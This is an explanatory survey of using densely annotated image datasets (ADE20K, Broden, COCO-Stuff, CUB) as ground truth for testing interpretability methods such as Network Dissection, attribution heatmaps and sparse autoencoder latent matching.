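# Densely annotated data as ground truth for testing interpretability methods

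## What interpretability methods claim and what could count as a known answer

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they produce their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who build a network choose how it trains but not what it learns. Training produces a very large collection of numbers with no names attached. Interpretability methods turn those numbers into statements a person can read, for instance that one part of a network responds to dogs, or that certain pixels led to the output "dog".

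Such statements are hard to check because nobody has a separate list of what the network contains. One remedy is to try the method where the answer is already known, either because people have labelled nearly everything in the input, down to a class name for every pixel (dense annotation), or because researchers constructed the data or the network themselves. An answer taken as known in this way is called a ground truth. It can test a method only if it describes the same thing the method makes claims about, and that condition fails more often than one might expect.

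### Finding concepts inside a network

A network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the input is $a^{(0)}$, and each layer applies a function to the result of the layer before it:

$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$$

The numbers in $a^{(l)}$ are the activations of layer $l$, and the last layer's activations are the output. A unit is a single neuron or, in many image networks, a single channel. A channel applies one filter across the whole image, producing a small map of activations.

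Concept detection starts from a named concept, such as "water", and searches for whatever inside the network responds to it. Researchers search single neurons and also directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations. They look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes.

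A linear probe uses labels to find such a direction. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation in one layer by a learned weight, adds the results and predicts from the sum whether the concept is present. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, and in its experiments the classes became steadily easier to separate with a probe from one layer to the next.

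A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a vector of $D$ activations, $a$, as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of $L$ entries, where $L$ is usually larger than $D$. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the encoder and the decoder as

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}^{\top}(a - b)), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}^{\top} z + b$$

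The encoder subtracts a bias $b$, multiplies by a weight matrix and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Each entry of the output $z$ is a latent, or learned feature. The decoder reconstructs the activations from the few active latents. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or caps the number of active latents. Nothing in this procedure refers to human concepts, so Klotz and colleagues argue that researchers have to measure how well latents match concepts rather than assume it from good reconstruction.

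### Finding the parts of an input that mattered

An attribution method answers a different question. It takes one input and one output and gives every part of the input a score for its importance to that output. For images the scores form a heatmap. Four methods come up again and again, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe how they work:

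- The plain gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel: how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.
- Integrated gradients accumulates such gradients along a path from a baseline input, often a black image, to the real one.
- Grad-CAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap.
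- Layer-wise relevance propagation hands the output score back through the network, layer by layer and by fixed rules, so that the pixel scores add up to the output.

These methods can produce quite different heatmaps for the same picture, and mathematics alone cannot determine which is right. Wang and colleagues explain that an input with $d$ features has $d$ unknown importance scores, which only have to add up to the prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Each method narrows the choice with extra requirements, which are reasonable but do not guarantee that the result describes the network.

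### Three truths about one photograph

For example, an annotator might outline the ship and the sea in a photograph, and a classifier might output "ship" whenever the lower part of the picture is water.

The outlines are a ground truth about the input, showing which pixels are ship and which are water. They don't establish what the network represents or what causes its output. A middle layer may well encode the shape of the hull, perhaps because the developers first trained the network on another task, even if the last layer gives that information no weight. The water causes the output "ship", since painting out the ship leaves the output unchanged and replacing the sea with grass changes it.

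*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real classifier close to this one. The paper compares a deep network with an older design that feeds statistics of small image patches into a linear classifier, using the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The two performed fairly similarly on boats, with average precision of 77% for the network and 71% for the older design. But in heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the network's relevance followed the outline of the boat, while the older classifier's lay mostly on the water at the bottom of the picture. Given a shipwreck on dry land, the older classifier output "aeroplane".

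A heatmap is arguably evidence that itself needs testing, and the same study tested the horse case more directly. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright mark, which the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted. When the researchers cut the mark out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the output became "horse". Both edits are interventions, in which researchers change one thing, hold the rest fixed and observe what follows.

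Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw part of this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They separate the features that make a label correct from the features that influence the model's prediction. They want explanations to match the features that influence the prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious cue.

The truth about representation is the hardest of the three to establish. A successful probe shows that a concept can be decoded from a layer. Joshi and colleagues treat this as evidence of association only, because it does not establish that changing the decoded concept would change the output, or even that the model represents the concept there. For example, if every ship in the probe's training data floats on water, a probe for "ship" can reach high accuracy by detecting water. Klotz and colleagues raise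 the same worry about SAE latents, which may track a background or an accompanying object instead of the labeled concept.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose two attribution methods each produce a heatmap for the water classifier, one covering the ship and the other covering the sea. The heatmap on the ship is wrong, but most people would prefer it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The heatmap on the ship is plausible but unfaithful, while the one on the sea is faithful but implausible to most people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions of both terms.

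Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement nor human labels. Labels record what a model should rely on, but an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the model's errors and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model computed its answer.

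Researchers nevertheless often compare heatmaps with object masks. The justification, according to an online survey of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German AI research centre, is the assumption that a model that predicts accurately probably relies on the intended features. Some researchers therefore test only on inputs that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. This helps less than it might seem, since the boat classifier was right about most boats because boats appear with water. When a heatmap misses the mask, the score alone doesn't show whether the method is bad or the model relied on something other than the object.

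The objection is much weaker against concept detection. "This unit is active where there is water" is a claim about how activations correlate with image content, and labels of that content test it directly. The labels are not enough to test the stronger claim that "the network uses this unit to recognise ships".

Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

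### Four labelled datasets

ADE20K comes closest to labelling everything. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes about 25,000 images of everyday scenes in which a single expert labelled every pixel, adding new class names as new objects turned up. The labels cover 3,169 classes, 476 of them parts of objects, such as the door of a car. ADE20K also supplies part of Broden, the collection of labels that Network Dissection uses to match single units to concepts.

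Even these labels are not perfectly stable. When the expert relabelled 61 images six months later, only 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The differences came in nearly equal parts from outlines drawn differently, different names for the same thing ("snow" one time, "ground" the next), and objects the expert missed in one round. Two outside annotators labelled 20 images and disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. A detector that matched one set of masks perfectly would therefore score well below perfect on another.

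*COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016) avoids some of this by fixing the list of names beforehand. It adds labels for 91 kinds of "stuff" (grass, sky) to the 164,000 photographs of the COCO dataset, which already had outlines for 80 kinds of "thing" (car, person). Software cut each image into about 1,000 small patches along visible edges, and annotators then labelled whole patches at a time. Only 6% of pixels remain unlabelled. In a trial on ten images, the patch method agreed with careful freehand labelling on 96.1% of pixels, about as well as two freehand attempts agreed with each other.

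CUB-200-2011 is dense in another way, with 312 yes-or-no attributes and the positions of 15 body parts recorded for each of its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species (Wah, Branson and colleagues, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Crowd workers marked the parts and answered the questions that yield the attributes, which include 15 possible belly colours. The attributes are not outlined in the images, and Wah and colleagues caution that they are more subjective and error-prone than the species names. The dataset's page at Caltech also warns that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, a standard training set, so a pretrained network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

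In Stanford AIMI's *CheXlocalize*, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as a collapsed lung or a pacemaker-like device, on 234 chest X-rays for validation and 668 for testing. Three other radiologists also outlined the findings on the test images, so researchers can compare a heatmap's score with a human score. The rest of each X-ray is unlabeled, so the annotation is not dense.

### Scoring a match

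Say that the annotator's mask of a small ship covers 40 pixels, that a method marks 50 pixels, and that 30 pixels lie in both. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are correct, 30/50 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the ship that the method found, 30/40 = 0.75. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by the combined area, which is 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so it comes to 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

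$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

For a single region, F1 always equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). The two therefore rank methods identically on that region, but F1 is higher for any partial match, so comparing an F1 from one study with an IoU from another would be a mistake. Recall means little by itself, because a method that marked every pixel in a 1,000-pixel image would have a recall of 1 even if the region covered only 40 pixels and the IoU was 0.04.

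The same formulas work when the items are whole photographs and the question is whether a latent is active on those showing a striped belly. But they all need a yes or no for each item, and activations and heatmaps come in degrees, so somebody must choose a cutoff. AUROC needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly drawn true item scores above a randomly drawn false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When true items are rare, AUROC can be high even if the highest-scoring items are all false. For example, it is 0.95 if 48 of the 960 pixels outside the ship score above every ship pixel and the rest score below them all.

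### Where known answers come from

Human labels are the most common source of known answers. They apply to natural images and anyone can reuse them, but they describe the input rather than the model. They are suited to testing claims about what a unit or latent responds to. For heatmaps, they measure plausibility, which is how well the heatmap matches human judgment.

Researchers can get more out of labels by editing the inputs one attribute at a time. Klotz and colleagues built pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. A latent for striped bellies should respond to the change, but one that only tracks the usual background of striped birds should not. The test depends on the edit changing nothing else. It also measures only activations, so it doesn't show whether the latent affects the network's output.

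With constructed data, a program generates the inputs and the designer decides which feature determines the label. The DFKI survey lists scenes made of simple shapes, mosaics of several pictures, and images carrying a planted trigger that switches the label. This is still, strictly, a truth about the data: a network trained on them may have latched onto some other feature that predicts the label equally well, and DFKI notes that not all such datasets rule this out. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore measure importance on the trained model itself. They remove one component $S_j$, say a bird's wings, and record how far the output falls:

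$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Removing the wings from a natural photograph leaves a hole, and whatever fills it may also affect the output. A generated picture can be redrawn without the wings. The formula still misses features that can substitute for each other. If the water and the hull would each be enough for the output "ship", removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

Constructed models provide the most complete known answers. Researchers build or train a network so that chosen components carry out a chosen computation, called a planted mechanism. Some have made transformers, the type of network behind language models, that contain a known circuit, meaning the subset of components and connections that does the task. Because the designers know what the network represents and what causes its output, they can check a method against both. However, they do not know how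 closely such a network resembles one that learned its own solution.

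## Matching single neurons to labelled image regions

Researchers used to find out what a unit in an image network responds to by collecting the pictures that activated it most and describing what those pictures had in common. A person had to do this for every unit, and large networks have thousands. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead used densely annotated images. They treated each unit as a program for outlining one concept, such as lamps, and scored its outlines against those drawn by people.

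### The Broden dataset

The human-drawn outlines come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". Bau and colleagues assembled it from ADE20K, two sets of outlines for objects and their parts, a collection of surface materials and one of textures. Software then gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most other labels apply to outlined regions. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

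The dataset has over 60,000 images, but the number of concepts is less clear. Bau and colleagues score each unit on 1,197 concepts, while the classes in their table (584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours) add up to 1,376. The table probably counts some names twice, since a door can be an object in a room or a part of a car. Figures in a later study, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), support this. It found outlines for 682 Broden concepts, whereas the table lists 861 objects, parts, materials and colours. The table's count is 179 higher in both comparisons, so all the repeated names are in those four categories, and 1,197 is the number of distinct names.

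The examples are very uneven. A colour appears in 59,250 images on average and a scene in only 38.

### How the method labels a unit

For a unit $k$ and a concept $c$, the procedure is:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation map, a coarse grid of numbers.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all images, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
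3. Enlarge each map to the size of the human mask by interpolating between grid points.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels form the unit's own mask, $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare it with the human mask $L_c(x)$, adding up overlaps and combined areas over the whole dataset before dividing:

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

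6. Repeat for every concept. If the best IoU is above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

The sums in step 5 include only images with at least one label from the concept's category, because an image from the texture collection, for example, has no object outlines. To describe a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that at least one of its units detects, which is the layer's number of unique detectors.

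Many of the results were as expected. In AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), colour and texture detectors were the most common in the first layers, while object and part detectors became more common towards conv5. Networks that learned to classify scenes had more unique detectors than networks that learned to classify objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising several things in it. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its inputs had no colour.

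### Human ratings and random rotations

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), describes the protocol. People had already written short descriptions of each unit. New raters saw a phrase and 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. The raters didn't know whether a person or the method had supplied the phrase.

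| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only units that people could describe, so the 71% at conv5 refers to 194 units rather than all 256. Acceptance also varied widely between kinds of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that, at conv5, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. Raters accepted 96% of the human labels for the same texture units. Some of the method's errors are understandable. For example, it labelled one conv4 unit "chequered" where people had written "windows".

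Agreement with people doesn't rule out that the method would find a label for almost anything. Testing 256 units against 1,197 concepts gives over 300,000 chances of a match. Bau and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they replaced the units of conv5 with random mixtures of units. At each location in an image, the layer's 256 activations form a vector $f(x)$. Multiplying it by a random rotation matrix $Q$ gives 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of the old ones. No information disappears, because the rest of the network, $g$, can undo the rotation first:

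$$g(Q^{\top} Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations reduced the number less. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers on the rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation. The individual units therefore line up with human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do, and this alignment is separate from how useful the layer is for classification. But the rotated layer still had a fifth as many unique detectors as the original, so a score above 0.04 does not by itself show that a unit is special.

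The result also depends on the design of the network. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation on a ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, and also found fewer interpretable units afterwards. They then removed the ReLU, a function that sets each unit's negative activations to zero, from the output of each block. Reordering units or scaling them by positive numbers has the same effect before a ReLU as after it, but this isn't true of a general rotation, so the ReLU distinguishes individual units from other directions. Without it, rotation no longer reduced the number of interpretable units. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point, rotation increased the number. Before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer interpretable units than the ResNet-50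 with the ReLU. There is little reason to search single units rather than directions in such layers.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the details of Network Dissection are much less impressive than its story. Even the best units shown in the Network Dissection paper reach an IoU of only about 0.30, and the paper gives no justification for its IoU cutoff of 0.04. Freiesleben takes 0.04 to mean that the unit and the human labels highlight the same regions in 4% of cases.

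Much of this is a consequence of the activation threshold. The following calculation is not in the paper but follows from its definitions. A unit is active on 0.5% of pixels by construction. If a concept covers a share $p$ of all pixels, and the unit and the concept overlap on a share $o$, then

$$IoU = \frac{o}{0.005 + p - o}$$

The overlap cannot exceed 0.005, so for any concept with $p$ above 0.005 the IoU is at most $0.005/p$. A unit that responds only to a concept covering 10% of pixels therefore scores at most 0.05. If the unit's activations were independent of the concept, the expected overlap would be $0.005p$ and the IoU would be about 0.005.

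| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU expected by chance | Share of active pixels that must show the concept for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.0033 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | impossible |

The cutoff is at least eight times the value expected by chance for any single concept, but it is very strict for large concepts and lenient for small ones. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels cannot have a detector, however good the unit is. For a concept that covers 1% of pixels, a unit can qualify even though seven out of eight of its active pixels show something else. Freiesleben's complaint therefore seems fair for small objects but not for large ones.

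These figures are approximate because the sums for each concept run over a subset of the images, where a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of pixels. Errors in the human masks lower the achievable scores further.

Bau and colleagues defend the cutoff by noting that other values change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks the same. The stable ranking supports comparisons between networks, which were their main use for the score, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit's label is justified.

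The 0.5% threshold also affects which label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues varied it and found that looser thresholds favour general concepts such as colours. A unit for paintings and a unit for horses, for example, both became detectors for "brown". A tight threshold shows what is distinctive about a unit but ignores nearly everything else it does. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* addresses this by computing the IoU for ranges of activation between a lower and an upper threshold, instead of only for the highest activations.

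### Units without a label

Most units match no concept. Freiesleben points out that even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units score above 0.04 for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some concepts match many units, up to 37 for "airplane".

If a unit matches no label, the result is hard to interpret, because a dataset can label every pixel and still leave out the concept the unit detects. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden. A unit that detects the legs of wooden stools would also go unlabelled, because it would overlap with only a small part of the area labelled "chair". The method can therefore show that a unit matches a concept on the list, but not that a unit is meaningless.

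The obvious remedy is to lengthen the list of concepts, and *Identifying Interpretable Action Concepts in Deep Networks* (Gutfreund, Feris and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding actions to Broden. In later work, members of the original team replaced the human masks with the output of a segmentation network, which can label any image but introduces its own mistakes.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the list of concepts but combined them with AND, OR and NOT into labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are far too many combinations to try, so they used a beam search that kept the ten best labels, extended each by one more concept, scored the results and again kept the best ten. They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099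 with labels of up to ten concepts.

For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A label combining ten concepts scored 0.17. It included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was misleading as well as incomplete.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful units was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They interpret it as a detector of vertical rails, another concept without a Broden label, so a person has to look at the pictures to make sense of the formula.

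Longer labels may score higher partly because of overfitting. A search that allows ten concepts also allows one, so the best score on the same images should rise or stay level as the limit grows, whatever the unit does. Testing the labels on new images would show how much of the improvement is overfitting. Beam search can also miss the best label. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this problem, and one of its algorithms saves time by estimating each candidate's IoU and computing it exactly only while the estimate is high enough to make the beam. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) goes beyond a fixed list of concept names, though it still measures success by IoU on labelled datasets, including COCO-Stuff.

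### Concepts spread over several units

A network may also represent a concept without having a unit for it. Fong and Vedaldi start from a counting argument: a layer has far fewer channels than there are things to recognise in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must be spread over several channels. For each of the 682 concepts with outlines, they learned a weight $w_k$ for every channel in a layer of AlexNet and predicted the mask from the weighted sum of the thresholded activations:

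$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

Here $A_k$ is the channel's activation map, the bracket is 1 where $A_k$ exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Setting all weights but one to zero leaves a single unit. They chose the best single unit and learned the weights on training images, then compared that unit with the weighted combination on separate validation images.

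The combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. The concepts where it did worse usually had fewer than 100 training images or objects that covered less than 1% of the picture. In conv5, performance peaked with about 16 of the 256 channels combined for objects, and with 128 for colours. Fong and Vedaldi also looked at results on individual images, which the dataset-wide IoU doesn't show. For "dog" and "train", the best single unit had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because no activation exceeded the threshold.

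Together with the rotation experiment, this suggests that single units match human concepts better than random directions but worse than directions chosen to match those concepts. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the weights are trained with labels. Like a linear probe, the weights show that a concept can be read from the layer, but not that the network uses it.

### Whether the network uses the unit

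That objection also applies to single units. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must affect what the network does with that concept. Network Dissection tests only the first condition.

In 2018, members of the original team tested the effect of removing units. Freiesleben reports that overall accuracy changed little, while the loss for individual classes averaged around 8% and reached 50% in one extreme case. He concludes that the units probably do not represent the concepts they were matched to, and expects that removing even all 37 airplane units would barely affect the recognition of airplanes.

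The last step is doubtful, because the airplane units may substitute for one another. Removing one could then change little even if the network relied heavily on the group. Removing all 37 together would be a much better test. Still, a high IoU isn't enough to show that the network uses a unit, and anyone who claims that it does needs to provide further evidence.

Mu and Andreas provide some evidence that the network uses the matched units. They studied the layer just before the output, where one can read off how strongly each unit counts towards each class. They could predictably change the network's classification of a photograph by pasting in image patches that activate chosen units. The scene classifier also tended to be more accurate on images where a well-matched unit was active (a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy).

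In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the same correlation was −0.60. The available concepts were mostly words and parts of speech, and a unit that closely matches such a simple label probably implements a shortcut, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. Whether a high IoU is a good sign for a network therefore depends on which concepts the researchers included.

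### Testing labels without masks

Newer methods write labels in free text, and nobody has masks for every possible phrase. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed generating the test images instead. Given the label "submarine", an image generator draws a set of submarines. The researchers run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and compare the neuron's activations. One score is AUROC, here the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. The other is the mean activation difference,

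$$MAD = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_a}$$

where $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the mean activations on generated and control images and $s_a$ is the standard deviation on the control images.

To check the test itself, Kopf and colleagues used neurons in the output layer, whose correct labels are the class names. The true labels had a mean AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random labels 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three labelling methods on hidden neurons of six networks:

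- INVERT chooses labels from an annotated dataset without needing masks, and had a mean AUROC between 0.73 and 0.96. It picks labels by AUROC in the first place, which may give it an advantage.
- CLIP-Dissect chooses words with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. It scored between 0.78 and 0.95.
- MILAN writes free descriptions of the most activating images, and scored between 0.44 and 0.65, close to guessing.

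MILAN's descriptions include phrases such as "white areas", which are hard for an image generator to depict. Its low scores may therefore partly reflect the generator's limits rather than the quality of the descriptions. All the methods did worse on early layers.

A more basic problem is that CoSy can't detect when a label is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to all dogs and a method labels it "dalmatian". The generated images of dalmatians will activate it strongly, but few of the control photographs will, so the label gets a high score.

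Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this kind of problem into a test for the scores themselves. Their example has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the dogs and the cat. The right label is "pet", but "animal" scores just as well if the score measures only how many of the active pictures fit the label, and "dog" does if it measures only how many of the pictures that fit the label activate the neuron. IoU separates the three labels, with 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

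The general version of the test starts from a neuron's correct concept. Deleting half of the concept's labels at random imitates a description that is too narrow, and doubling the number of labels by adding random ones imitates a description that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. Of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tried on vision and language models, only five passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. When half the labels were missing, CoSy's version of AUROC fell for only 53% of neurons, and the mean activation difference fell for only 60%. Both are unreliable for rare concepts, because too few images are mislabelled to affect the average.

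By this standard, Network Dissection's IoU is a sound score, regardless of whether 0.04 is the right cutoff. The human ratings are less sound, because the raters saw only a unit's most active patches and so could not tell when a label such as "animal" was too broad. A common shortcut for testing descriptions of neurons in language models has a similar weakness. It uses a sample that is half top activations and half random text, and with that sampling even correlation failed the test for labels that are too broad.

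Oikarinen and colleagues also ranked the scores by how well they identified the correct labels of neurons whose function is known, such as those in the output layer. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while IoU and F1 both reached 0.81. This is probably because correlation uses the full range of activations instead of a threshold. Output neurons are an easy case, since training ties each one to a single class name. The correct labels are not known for hidden neurons, or for the latents of sparse autoencoders, to which Klotz and colleagues apply the same kind of label matching.

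## Scoring sparse autoencoder features with labels and edited images

Klotz and colleagues match latents to labels of whole photographs, such as "striped belly" in CUB or "umbrella" in COCO, instead of to outlined regions. For each photograph, they record whether annotators gave it the label and whether the latent is active (above zero). An SAE sets most latents to exactly zero on any one image, so the researchers don't need a threshold like Network Dissection's 0.5%. The F1 score between the two yes-or-no lists measures how well the latent matches the label.

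The simplest procedure matches each label to the latent with the highest F1. This works badly when an SAE splits one concept across several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose one latent is active on the striped bellies of sparrows and another on those of woodpeckers, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. Each latent has perfect precision but misses half the birds, so its F1 is only 0.67, even though the two together would match the label perfectly.

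### Building a coalition of latents

Klotz and colleagues therefore look for a small group of latents, a coalition, that reproduces the labels. A coalition is active on an image if at least one of its latents is (a logical OR). Taking the latents with the highest individual scores tends to produce near-duplicates, so they adapted matching pursuit, an older technique from signal processing that picks each new component to account for what the earlier ones left over. Their version, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), has these steps:

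1. Start with an empty coalition and a list of all photographs that carry the label. This list is the residual.
2. Compare every latent with the residual and pick the one with the highest $F_\beta$.
3. Remove from the residual every photograph on which that latent is active.
4. Add the latent to the coalition and compute the coalition's F1 against the original labels.
5. If the F1 has risen, return to step 2. If it hasn't, drop the latent and stop. Stop also at a maximum size, by default three latents.

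The score in step 2 is a version of F1 that can favour precision $P$ over recall $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1, and $\beta = 0.5$ gives precision more weight. Precision matters more here because the latents are combined with OR, so later latents can recover missed positives but cannot remove a false positive.

For example, take six photographs, the first four of which have the label "striped belly", and three latents:

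| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | | |
| Latent A | on | on | on | off | off | off | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Latent B | off | off | on | on | off | off | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Latent C | on | on | on | on | on | off | 0.89 | 0.83 |

One-to-one matching picks C, although C is also active on photograph 5, which might show a spotted belly. FBMP with $\beta = 0.5$ picks A first, which leaves only photograph 4 in the residual. On that residual, B scores 0.56, C scores 0.24 and A scores zero, so FBMP adds B to the coalition. The coalition is now active on exactly the first four photographs, which raises its F1 from 0.86 to 1, and the search stops because the residual is empty. With $\beta = 1$, FBMP would have picked C first and stopped with an F1 of 0.89.

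Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern on CUB, where $\beta = 1$ selected good first latents but stopped improving the match early. When they allowed up to 20 latents, half of the attributes needed no more than five. Adding latents in order of their individual F1 scores instead made the match worse as the group grew. For one SAE trained on COCO, ten latents chosen that way scored 0.16, compared with 0.40 for FBMP (both after subtracting a baseline, explained below).

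Combining latents with OR limits what a coalition can represent. The paper's example of splitting is a "striped belly" divided into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. An OR of those two would be active on nearly every bird with a visible belly, so this case would need an AND. One formula in the paper shows an AND, but the algorithm and the later test with edited images both use OR. FBMP therefore suits concepts that an SAE has split into subtypes, but not concepts that require several latents to be active together.

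Reducing activations to on or off also discards information, which is probably why F1 did worse than correlation in Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison. But in Klotz and colleagues' tests, a matching pursuit that used the raw activations did much worse than FBMP on CUB, though it was competitive on COCO with small and medium dictionaries. This comparison is biased towards FBMP, because the final score is an F1 on binary activations. Klotz and colleagues also discard the information deliberately, because they think a latent whose strength distinguishes several concepts shouldn't count as a clean match for one of them.

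### Subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder

Averaging the final F1 over all labels gives an SAE's MATCHScore. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has many more chances of a lucky match than one of 128, so Klotz and colleagues repeat the matching with an SAE of the same size whose weights are still random, and subtract its score:

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{rng}}$$

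The baseline $F_{1,\text{rng}}$ rose steadily with dictionary size in every combination of dataset and network tested. It includes more than luck, because an untrained SAE still receives real image embeddings. Its latents are random directions in the embedding space, much like the random mixtures of units in Bau and colleagues' rotation control. Subtracting the baseline therefore also removes whatever a random direction detects.

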